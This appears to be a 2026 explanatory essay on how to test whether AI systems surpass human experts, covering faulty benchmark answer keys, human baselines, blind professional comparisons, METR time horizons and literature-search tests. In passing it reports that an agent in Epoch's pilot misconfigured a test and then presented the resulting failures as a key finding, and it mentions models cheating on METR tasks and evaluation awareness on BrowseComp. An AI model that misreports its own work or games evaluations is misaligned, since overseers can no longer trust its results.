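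The reviewers were probably right about most of the questions they rejected. One of these, about the angles between stars as two observers see them, asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The answer key gives −√2, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. But other cases were less clear. Two reviewers judged 84 of the 98 failed questions, and a third decided the 13 on which they disagreed about whether the question or the model was at fault. Even if all 13 had been counted as the model's errors, its score would have been about 71%.

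The 86 rejected questions also imply a maximum score of about 57% on the original set, if no sound answer could match their answer keys. Kimi K3, a model that played no part in selecting the questions for review, matched the key at least once in four attempts on 55% of the original questions.

Dropping questions could have raised the PHYBench score only to about 30%, and most of the improvement came from better grading. CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives the clearest comparison. The team kept 49 of its 50 questions and used the same grader before and after, so the rise from 61% to 87% comes almost entirely from repairing questions and answer keys. Some repairs added a missing assumption, which may have made those questions slightly easier.

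CritPt's answers are secret, so the reviewers had to solve the questions themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against the reviewers' answers on 56 questions in their original wording, compared with an official score of 32.3% on all 70. Outsiders can't tell how much of that gap comes from errors in the official answers and how much from the official grader. Separately, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

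The remaining errors were often failures to answer the question asked. In all four attempts at one HLE problem, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

### TheoPhysEval

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer exam designed to avoid most of these faults. It contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. Each problem had to relate to current research, and its solution had to be known, easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. The organisers asked contributors for the hardest problems they could think of, but didn't reject problems that a model could solve. This kept the exam from favouring problems with wrong answer keys, as that kind of filtering does.

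Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to give a new answer. One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from black-hole physics, in four dimensions. A published paper covered the five-dimensional case, and one of its authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Chandra and colleagues think other experts would have needed several days. They asked for numerical answers wherever possible, so that the grader didn't have to decide whether two formulas were equivalent.

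Each agent, a model connected to tools, worked alone and usually had up to eight hours per problem. It took the exam once with web access and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without | Cost with web access, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
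| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

Astra's 49 correct answers cost about $2.30 per problem. Most agents did about as well without web access, although many problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. GLM did better offline, mainly because online it made an early sign error that carried through a series of linked problems.

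A score of 49 out of 50 leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't work this close to 100%, since its upper end would be 102%. Wilson's interval does:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.98, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6%, so Astra's failure rate on such problems could be anywhere from about one in ten to less than one in 200. The interval assumes that the problems are a random sample, but the organisers largely invited people they knew. Each agent also ran only once, so we don't know whether Astra would solve the same 49 problems again. Its lead over Opus could be due to chance. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved and three more, but if two equally good systems differed on three problems, one or the other would solve all three a quarter of the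 time.

Astra's score was lower at first because its answers to several problems differed from the key. When the organisers consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and all the corrected solutions agreed with Astra. This is the paper's most direct evidence of better-than-expert calculation, because Astra correctly solved problems that specialists had chosen themselves and got wrong. But the organisers seem to have rechecked the key mainly where Astra disagreed with it, so they would have missed any error that Astra shared with a contributor. Such shared errors are possible because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems.

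Chandra and colleagues write that some models "may have already surpassed the best human researchers" at concrete calculations. No physicist sat the exam, so the claim rests on the contributors' mistakes and on estimates of how long experts would take. The evidence for superhuman breadth is much stronger, because Astra solved all but one of the problems and the organisers doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them.

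Like olympiad problems, these calculations leave out much of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has to construct a theory and choose a question before reaching a checkable calculation. A good researcher who gets stuck also looks for an easier problem that is still interesting. In the organisers' experience, which they admit they can't quantify, agents are bad at changing direction like this and tend to propose problems full of dull detail. Ansari and colleagues similarly report that agents of a kind that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures failed to fully solve any of the open physics problems they tried. The difference between set calculations and research matters beyond physics because most benchmarks test narrowly defined tasks, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) observes.

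### Answers known by construction

Evaluators can set problems they couldn't solve themselves if they create the answer first, as when they multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. *ASP-Bench* (2026), a set of logic and scheduling puzzles, uses such "planted" solutions for many of its hard versions. For example, an evaluator can write a valid timetable for 500 classes and then make up rules that it obeys.

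Planting an answer can leave clues to it in the problem. Take a puzzle with many true-or-false variables, where each rule lists three variables with a value for each, and at least one of the three must match its listed value. The evaluator picks a hidden solution, generates random rules, and keeps only those the solution satisfies. Of the eight ways to assign values in a rule, seven are allowed, and a given variable has its hidden value in four of those seven, or about 57%. With enough rules, a solver can recover the solution by counting which value is listed more often for each variable, without doing the reasoning the puzzle seems to require.

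Constructed problems are not always hard. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates new puzzles from a pool so large that a model is unlikely to have seen them, and its checking program accepts any valid answer. But its true-or-false puzzles have at most eight variables, so there are at most 256 combinations, and a laptop can try them all instantly. A good score shows that a language model can carry out a procedure reliably, which is far from superhuman.

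In an inverse problem, the evaluator starts with a cause, computes its effect and asks the AI system to work out the cause from the effect. The one TheoPhysEval problem that no agent solved was an inverse problem. Agents had to find a differential equation with at most five terms that produces a given curve. The contributor's equation contains fractional derivatives, a generalisation of ordinary derivatives, and a term that depends on the curve's earlier values. Chandra and colleagues concede that this stretches the phrase "differential equation" and that other equations may fit. They would have accepted any good fit, but it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to weak physics rather than not guessing the kind of equation the contributor had in mind.

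Hector Zenil and colleagues claim that their test, SuperARC, measures progress towards superintelligence without any reference to humans. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) explains that the test defines intelligence as compression, the ability to find a short description that reproduces the data and predicts what comes next. For example, a program that squares each whole number in turn is shorter than one that lists the first thousand squares, and unlike the list, it also gives the next term.

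The theory behind this uses two quantities. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the data x. The algorithmic probability m(x) is the chance of producing x by running a random program, so that a program of length L contributes 2^(−L). Up to a constant,

K(x) = −log₂ m(x)

A random program is most likely to produce data that have a short description, which links compression to prediction. No algorithm can compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, for every x. An evaluator who generates a sequence with a 200-bit program knows only that K(x) is at most 200 bits. A system might find a shorter program, which anyone could confirm by running it, so the test has no obvious top score.

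Models from early 2025 did badly on SuperARC. They mostly produced programs that just printed the data, and newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, took this as a sign that they are not converging on anything like general intelligence. His conclusion depends on the premise that compression is intelligence, which the test assumes and cannot establish. The results also predate the current models, and without human scores they don't show whether the models were worse than people at the task.

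Like bar exams, other exams may not measure in a model what they measure in people. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) concludes that such a test measures only an AI system's "performance on the test itself". This is a serious objection to generated puzzles, which resemble few tasks that people need done. It is a weaker objection to TheoPhysEval, whose problems are close to what supervisors give new graduate students and what some researchers publish as minor papers.

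### The shortage of people who can write harder questions

Planted answers suit puzzles better than law or medicine, where an expert has to write each question. Esposito and Zhang explain why this gets harder as models improve. In their model, the power of a question to separate the best systems is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models and z, between 0 and 1, is the question's exposure to contamination and similar gaming. The function φ peaks at zero, so a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the models' ability. Questions that every model solves, or that none does, separate nothing. As c rises, evaluators need harder questions, and fewer people can write them. A writer needs deep knowledge of the field, judgement that no rulebook contains, a sense of how models fail and skill at designing tests. Ten thousand less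 expert writers can't replace a hundred of the best ones, because they mostly produce questions the models already solve.

Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of a question rises ever faster with its difficulty. They support this with pay data on over 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. The professionals earned more per hour for this work than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This shows that scarce judgement is expensive, but the data cover many kinds of work besides writing exam questions, so they don't show how fast the cost of those questions will rise.

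TheoPhysEval suggests that in some fields money may not be enough to get sufficiently hard questions. Its contributors were leading specialists, yet the best agent had little trouble with the hardest problems they supplied under the rules. Those rules excluded results that contributors meant to publish soon, which are likely to be their most demanding. Reviewers can be scarce too. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only 56 of CritPt's 70 questions because they couldn't find enough experts in the right subfields.

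## Side-by-side comparisons with experts at work

No physicist took TheoPhysEval, so we can't tell from its scores how far the best agents are ahead of a working specialist. Evaluators can measure this directly by giving people and machines the same work and comparing the results. This also lets them test work that has no answer key, such as a treatment plan or a legal brief, because a grader can often tell which of two pieces is better without knowing what a perfect one looks like. But measuring human performance is an experiment in its own right, and evaluators have often run it badly.

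### How early human baselines went wrong

By 2023, language models had surpassed the human scores on several well-known tests of language understanding. The human baseline ranked eighth on the public leaderboard for SuperGLUE, a set of ten such tests, and thirtieth on the leaderboard for SQuAD2.0, a reading test. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from.

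The systems usually answered every question in a test, while people answered only a sample. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the set. They scored 89.0%, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. But the human score has a 95% margin of error of about six points, so the system's 3.4-point lead could be due to chance.

The benchmarks also combined people's answers in different ways. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score of 80% is an average of individual results. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the human score of 93.6% comes from the majority vote of five people. The leaderboard called both scores "human", but voting alone can produce a gap of that size. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority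 is right about 94% of the time.

Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low wages lowered some of the human scores. Some answer keys were also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key lists as true the statement that washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a system may have picked up statistical patterns in the training questions that lead it to the key's answer. The claims of superhuman language understanding therefore had no sound basis, though people were not necessarily better at these tests.

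### Designing a fair baseline

A human baseline has to come from the group named in the claim, so a claim about radiologists needs practising radiologists, preferably from more than one hospital. Screening can also change whom the baseline represents. For six of its tasks, SuperGLUE used only crowd workers who had done at least as well as the median worker in training. This is a sensible way to get careful answers, but the resulting baseline describes the better-performing half of the workers.

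Participants usually need professional pay and a bonus for good work. They also need as much time as the task would take them at work, or the evaluator will measure speed. Their usual tools now often include a chatbot, so the evaluator has to decide whether to allow one and check that participants comply. If it is too expensive to have experts answer every question, the fair comparison is between their score and the system's score on the questions they did answer.

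Graders shouldn't know whether a model or an expert produced the work they are grading. Removing names is not always enough, because a model's formatting or recurring phrases can reveal the source. A careful evaluator therefore asks the graders to guess the source of each piece and reports how often they were right.

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and used what they learned to write a checklist covering design, recruitment, analysis and documentation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes similar questions in a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Under STREAM, a developer describes who the human participants were, how it recruited them, how it brought out their best performance and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline explains why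 it has none and offers another point of comparison.

Reporting still falls well short of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM and found that the reports included many details inconsistently and left out a few. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that only one of the 49 with a human baseline stated a time limit for the human participants.

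### How many experts are enough

The size of the human sample can affect the conclusion of a comparison. For example, suppose specialists' true scores on a diagnostic test follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 6, and an AI system scores 79. The system beats about 93% of specialists, but in a profession of 1,000, about 67 are still better than the system, and the best would score around 89.

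Five specialists are enough to show that the system beats the average. The standard error of their mean score is about 2.7 points, and the system's lead is nine. But five are far too few to find the people who beat it. If a share q of specialists is better than the system, the chance that a random sample of n people includes none of them is

(1 − q)^n

With q at 0.067 and n at 5, this is 71%. Most of the time, the evaluator could truthfully announce that the system had beaten every expert tested. The same formula gives the largest share of better experts that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence:

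q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Experts tested | Chance that the system beats them all | Share of experts who could still be better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 78% |
| 5 | 71% | 45% |
| 20 | 25% | 14% |
| 50 | 3% | 6% |

These figures are calculated as if each person's score measured their ability exactly. Real tests have a limited number of questions, which makes the comparison even less precise.

### Doctors and emergency patients

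*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, a December 2024 preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, compared OpenAI's o1-preview model with doctors who had answered the same problems in earlier studies. On cases about how to manage a patient, the model's median score was in the high 80s out of 100, while doctors had scored 34 with conventional reference sources and 41 with GPT-4. The model did no better than GPT-4 at estimating probabilities.

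The gap in the management cases is very large, but part of it may be due to the length of the model's answers. A scoring guide that gives points for each relevant consideration rewards long answers, and a model can write one in seconds.

The version published in *Science* in 2026 includes a stronger test with 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors read the same records and gave their diagnoses. Other doctors graded the diagnoses without being told whether each came from o1 or a doctor, and they could rarely guess. At triage, when the records held the least information, o1 was right or very close for 67% of patients, and the two doctors for 55% and 50%. At admission, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the doctors.

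The emergency comparison used identical cases, identical information and blind grading, which few human baselines have. But it included only two doctors, so even a clear win over both would be compatible with most of their colleagues being better than o1 (first row of the table above). The doctors and o1 also worked from records without examining patients. Reading records is only part of a doctor's diagnostic work, and it is the part that suits a language model best.

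### Professional work, graded blind

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, extends blind comparison to 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work and to supply the finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human's product with a model's without being told which was which. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

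Counting ties this way inflates the models' scores. If graders call a tie in a fifth of comparisons, a model exactly as good as the experts wins or ties 60% of the time. A figure of 83% is well above that, which is good evidence that the model's documents are better than a typical expert's. It is little evidence about the best experts, because each task compares the model with one professional's single attempt. The choice of tasks matters too. OpenAI chose occupations from the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake for anyone tracking the strongest models, and they built their own test around fields such as chip design and quantitative trading.

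Epoch AI tests whether it would accept a model's work on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria for these tasks on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the work is two-thirds automated, because the models may have met the easier criteria and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. In one pilot experiment, Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

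Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score, so it measures performance on the work that is still hard and understates how much of the whole job a model can do.

In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks and found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

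The GDPval and Epoch results are compatible. A document can beat one expert's version and still need corrections before anyone would use it, and Epoch's tasks require the model to gather more of the context itself. Epoch is also a single employer with five categories of task, so its results may not apply to a law firm or a hospital.

### Whole research projects

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on physics research from the first literature search to the finished paper. For the benchmark, 42 physicists turned their own projects into 56 tasks. An agent receives the kind of brief a supervisor gives at the start of a project and has up to ten hours to hand in numerical results and a manuscript. Test scripts check the numbers, and a reviewing model checks the manuscript against criteria written by the physicist who did the original work. The agent passes only if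 all the numbers are right and the work meets every essential criterion.

Each of the 22 models tried every task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 27.4% (46 of 168 runs). Judged on its numbers alone, it was right in 45.8% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, which solved 49 of TheoPhysEval's 50 calculations, passed 23.2% of its runs.

To find out why Astra failed, the team read all 168 of its runs at a slightly lower effort setting. You and colleagues found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of the 143 failed runs and poor physical intuition in 34%, with some runs showing both. In a typical lapse, Astra checked a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. Missing physics knowledge was seldom the reason for failure. The review also found nine runs that should have passed, which would raise the pass rate for these runs from 14.9% to 20.2%. Faulty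 grading therefore explains much less here than in the Yale audit.

No physicist attempted the tasks under the agents' conditions. Contributors supplied their own papers for 33 tasks, and these scored 96.2% on average against the written criteria, but the contributors had also written the criteria. The original projects took about 270 days on average. Hardly any physicist could finish one in ten hours, so an agent that passes has shown superhuman speed. Failing doesn't show that an agent is worse than a specialist given the same ten hours, because specialists needed months to reach the standard.

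### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time to measure what they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

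METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

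p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and b equal to 1 succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for AI. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute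 one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added evidence from newer public models, and its full title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

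Long horizons are hard to measure because finding the 50% point requires tasks that the model often fails, and long tasks are scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. METR labels any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The November update includes much longer tasks, but their human times are also estimates.

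The human times also have problems. According to emptysqua.re, people in the original study had to stop after eight hours, and METR left failed attempts out of the average. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth, who would have needed 16, gives up. METR's method would put the task's length at two hours, but counting the fourth person would raise it to about 3.4. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens the horizons by 28–47%. However, METR thinks its times are too long for people who already know a project, since its participants start with no background. The growth rate of the horizons is more certain than their length, since the doubling time never changed by more than 10% in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis.

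A time horizon mixes difficulty with reliability, so a long one is not in itself evidence of superhuman ability. With b equal to 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails about one in 13 one-hour tasks, some of which a competent professional would almost never fail. The horizon also depends on work that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff found none useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

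Ordinary work seems to be harder for models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% reliability with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and found them 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's benchmark index, so some of the difference may come from the conversion, but a conversion error seems unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

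### A human alone or a human using AI

Many professionals now work with AI, so comparing AI with a person who doesn't use it can seem artificial. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want evaluators to shift their attention to teams of people and AI, mainly because benchmarks steer development and tests of AI against people reward systems that replace workers. This argument is about what the field should build, so it doesn't invalidate comparisons between AI alone and people without AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that testing AI alone answers a different question.

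Testing whether an AI system is better than people requires comparing it with people who have ordinary tools but no AI. Someone using the same model could copy its answer, and a tie would then show nothing about the ability of either. Whether people still contribute anything is a separate question, which requires comparing three groups: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues came close to this design in a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had prepared, had a median score of 92%.

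Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people and AI together appraised medical evidence with 89–96% accuracy, better than either did alone. They also cite research by Bansal and others showing that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse, because its users find it harder to predict when it will be wrong. A team's performance therefore can't be inferred from its members' individual scores.

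Studies in real clinics have mostly tested clinicians who use AI. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, compared nearly 40,000 patient visits with and without a model that warned clinicians of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to the doctors who reviewed the records. The study found no significant difference in whether patients felt better afterwards. These results support using the model to catch clinicians' mistakes, but they don't show how well it would perform without them.

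Some evaluators no longer include a group working without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures how much more useful one model is than the other, but it can't show how either model, or a researcher using it, compares with a researcher working without AI.

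## Tests that require combining many sources

The most obvious limit on human professionals is how much they can read. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, counted 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 on superconductivity, the ability of some materials to conduct electricity without resistance. A physicist who read one an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about 90 years to read them all. Many copies of a language model working in parallel could do so within days, so tasks that depend on a whole literature are a likely place for AI systems to exceed humans.

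Reading more sources helps a system only if it can combine them. A test of this ability has to rule out the possibility that the system found the answer on a single page or remembered it.

### Five abilities in one score

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a link between two groups of medical papers that didn't cite each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which no paper had proposed, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea.

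Swanson had to find both groups of papers, even though a search for Raynaud's treatments would not have turned up the fish oil papers. He had to read them correctly and, where studies disagreed, decide which to trust. He also had to infer something that no single paper stated and cite papers that supported each step. An AI system can be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at another, and a single score for the final answer doesn't measure them separately.

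### Changing the sources

Evaluators can separate some of these abilities by repeating the same questions while varying which sources the system can use, a method called source ablation. Without any sources, the system has to rely on memory. If the evaluator supplies all the right documents, the system only has to read and combine them. With open search, it also has to find them.

The invented scores below come from three tests in which the evaluator believes that every question requires two documents, A and B.

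| Sources given | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 74% |
| A only | 22% | 75% | 76% |
| B only | 18% | 12% | 75% |
| A and B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Open search | 60% | 60% | 79% |

The evidence of combination is the questions that the system answers with both documents but with neither alone. An evaluator who keeps the result for each question can count them. If only the totals are available, their share is at least

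c = s(A and B) − s(A) − s(B)

where each s is a score from the table. On test 1 this is 80 − 22 − 18, so the system must have combined documents on at least 40% of the questions. On test 2 the result is negative, and the whole score could come from reading a single document. On test 3 the system mostly remembers the answers. TheoPhysEval, where most agents did about as well without web access, seems closer to test 3 than to test 1.

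Open search lowers the score on test 1 by 20 points because the system has to find the documents itself. An evaluator should repeat each condition, since a system that answers erratically will sometimes succeed by luck when given both documents. Even a clear result on test 1 shows only that the system combines sources. To show that it does so better than people, the evaluator has to test people with the same documents.

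### BrowseComp

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test how well agents find obscure facts on the web. Jason Wei, who also wrote the essay on verification discussed earlier, led the project. Each question writer started with an answer, collected details about it that are each true of many other things, and asked for the one thing that matches them all.

One sample question asks for a paper published between 2018 and 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. Its first author had been an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and its fourth author at the University of Pennsylvania. Anyone can check a proposed paper in a few minutes, but finding it could mean looking up author backgrounds for thousands of papers. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the trainers who wrote the questions also confirmed that the models of the time could not solve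 them. Writing a question backwards from a known answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is unique, because the writer knows that one paper fits but hasn't checked all the others.

Trainers then attempted 1,255 of the 1,266 questions without help from a chatbot, and none attempted questions they had written. They could give up after two hours and did so on 71% of the questions. Of their answers to the rest, 86% matched the key, so they got about a quarter of the questions right.

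When BrowseComp launched, GPT-4o with web browsing scored 1.9%, and Deep Research, an OpenAI agent built for long searches, scored 51.5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams of agents can do a little better, with R&D World (2026) giving 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 working as one agent and 93.3% for several. With 1,266 questions, the 95% margin of error on a score near 91% is about 1.5 points either way, so the test no longer separates the leading models. Some of the answers have also leaked onto the public web, as Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes.

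The agents score far higher than the humans, but the comparison favours the agents. The question writers aimed for questions that another person couldn't solve in ten minutes, which lowers the human score by design. The trainers were not professional researchers either, and a reference librarian or an investigative journalist might have done much better. The agents also had far larger resources. Steel.dev, which keeps a table of reported scores, lists a limit of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) for Claude Opus 5, or roughly seven million words. A person can read about 30,000 words in two hours.

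BrowseComp mainly measures the ability to find information. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed this in *BrowseComp-Plus* by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. To build the collection, they asked OpenAI's o3 model to locate web pages supporting each answer, and student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. They confirmed that the documents supported every clue for 830 questions. The team then added misleading documents from related searches.

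GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% when it searched this collection with BM25, a standard program that matches keywords, and 35.4% with a newer search program that matches meaning. When the team gave it the right documents instead of having it search, it scored 93.5%.

GPT-5 scored 70.1% with the better search program, twice GPT-4.1's score, partly because it made more searches, about 22 per question to GPT-4.1's nine. A later experiment, *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), found that supplying all the evidence still raised agents' accuracy by more than 55 points, and by roughly 65 to 75 points when the evidence had been translated into other languages. All the agents also did somewhat worse with translated evidence even when they were given it, so reading across languages was a separate difficulty from finding the evidence.

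GPT-4.1's 93.5% is weaker evidence that it can combine sources than it appears. Each question has an average of 6.1 supporting documents, of which 2.9 contain the final answer. A model given only relevant documents may answer with a name that recurs in them, without checking every clue. Testing the model on each document alone would show how often this happens. Until that is done, the BrowseComp scores support the claim that agents find obscure facts better than the trainers could in two hours, but they provide little evidence about how well agents combine sources.

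### PaperQA2 and the claim of superhuman synthesis

FutureHouse, which later found errors in Humanity's Last Exam, had made a stronger claim a year earlier. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested an agent called PaperQA2 on three tasks. PaperQA2 searches for papers, ranks and summarises the passages relevant to a question, follows citations to further papers, and writes an answer.

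The first task was LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about hard-to-find details in recent biology papers. Nine people who had or were studying for a PhD each answered some of the questions. Their conditions were more generous than in most human baselines, since they had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on how well they did.

On LitQA2, PaperQA2 and the human participants could both decline to answer. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all questions correctly and the people 67.7%, which is no real difference. The claim of superhuman performance is based on precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which was 85.2% for PaperQA2 and 73.8% for the people. Per 100 questions, PaperQA2 got about 12 wrong and declined 22, while the people got about 24 wrong and declined eight. PaperQA2 therefore didn't find more of the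 answers, but it was better at recognising when it didn't have one, which is valuable to a scientist who would act on a wrong answer. LitQA2 also doesn't test the ability to combine sources, because its writers looked for facts that ideally appear in only one paper.

The second task comes closer to requiring a system to combine many sources. WikiCrow, a system built on PaperQA2, wrote encyclopedia articles about 240 human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. Each article took about eight minutes and cost about $4.50. Experts then graded 375 statements without knowing whether each came from WikiCrow or Wikipedia.

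| Share of statements | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, and the source supports it | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited, but the source doesn't support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

WikiCrow's statements were clearly better supported than Wikipedia's. But Wikipedia's volunteers may not be specialists in the gene they write about, and they don't all cite as carefully as the author of a journal review would. The experts also graded only what the articles contained, so an article could score perfectly without mentioning the gene's most important function.

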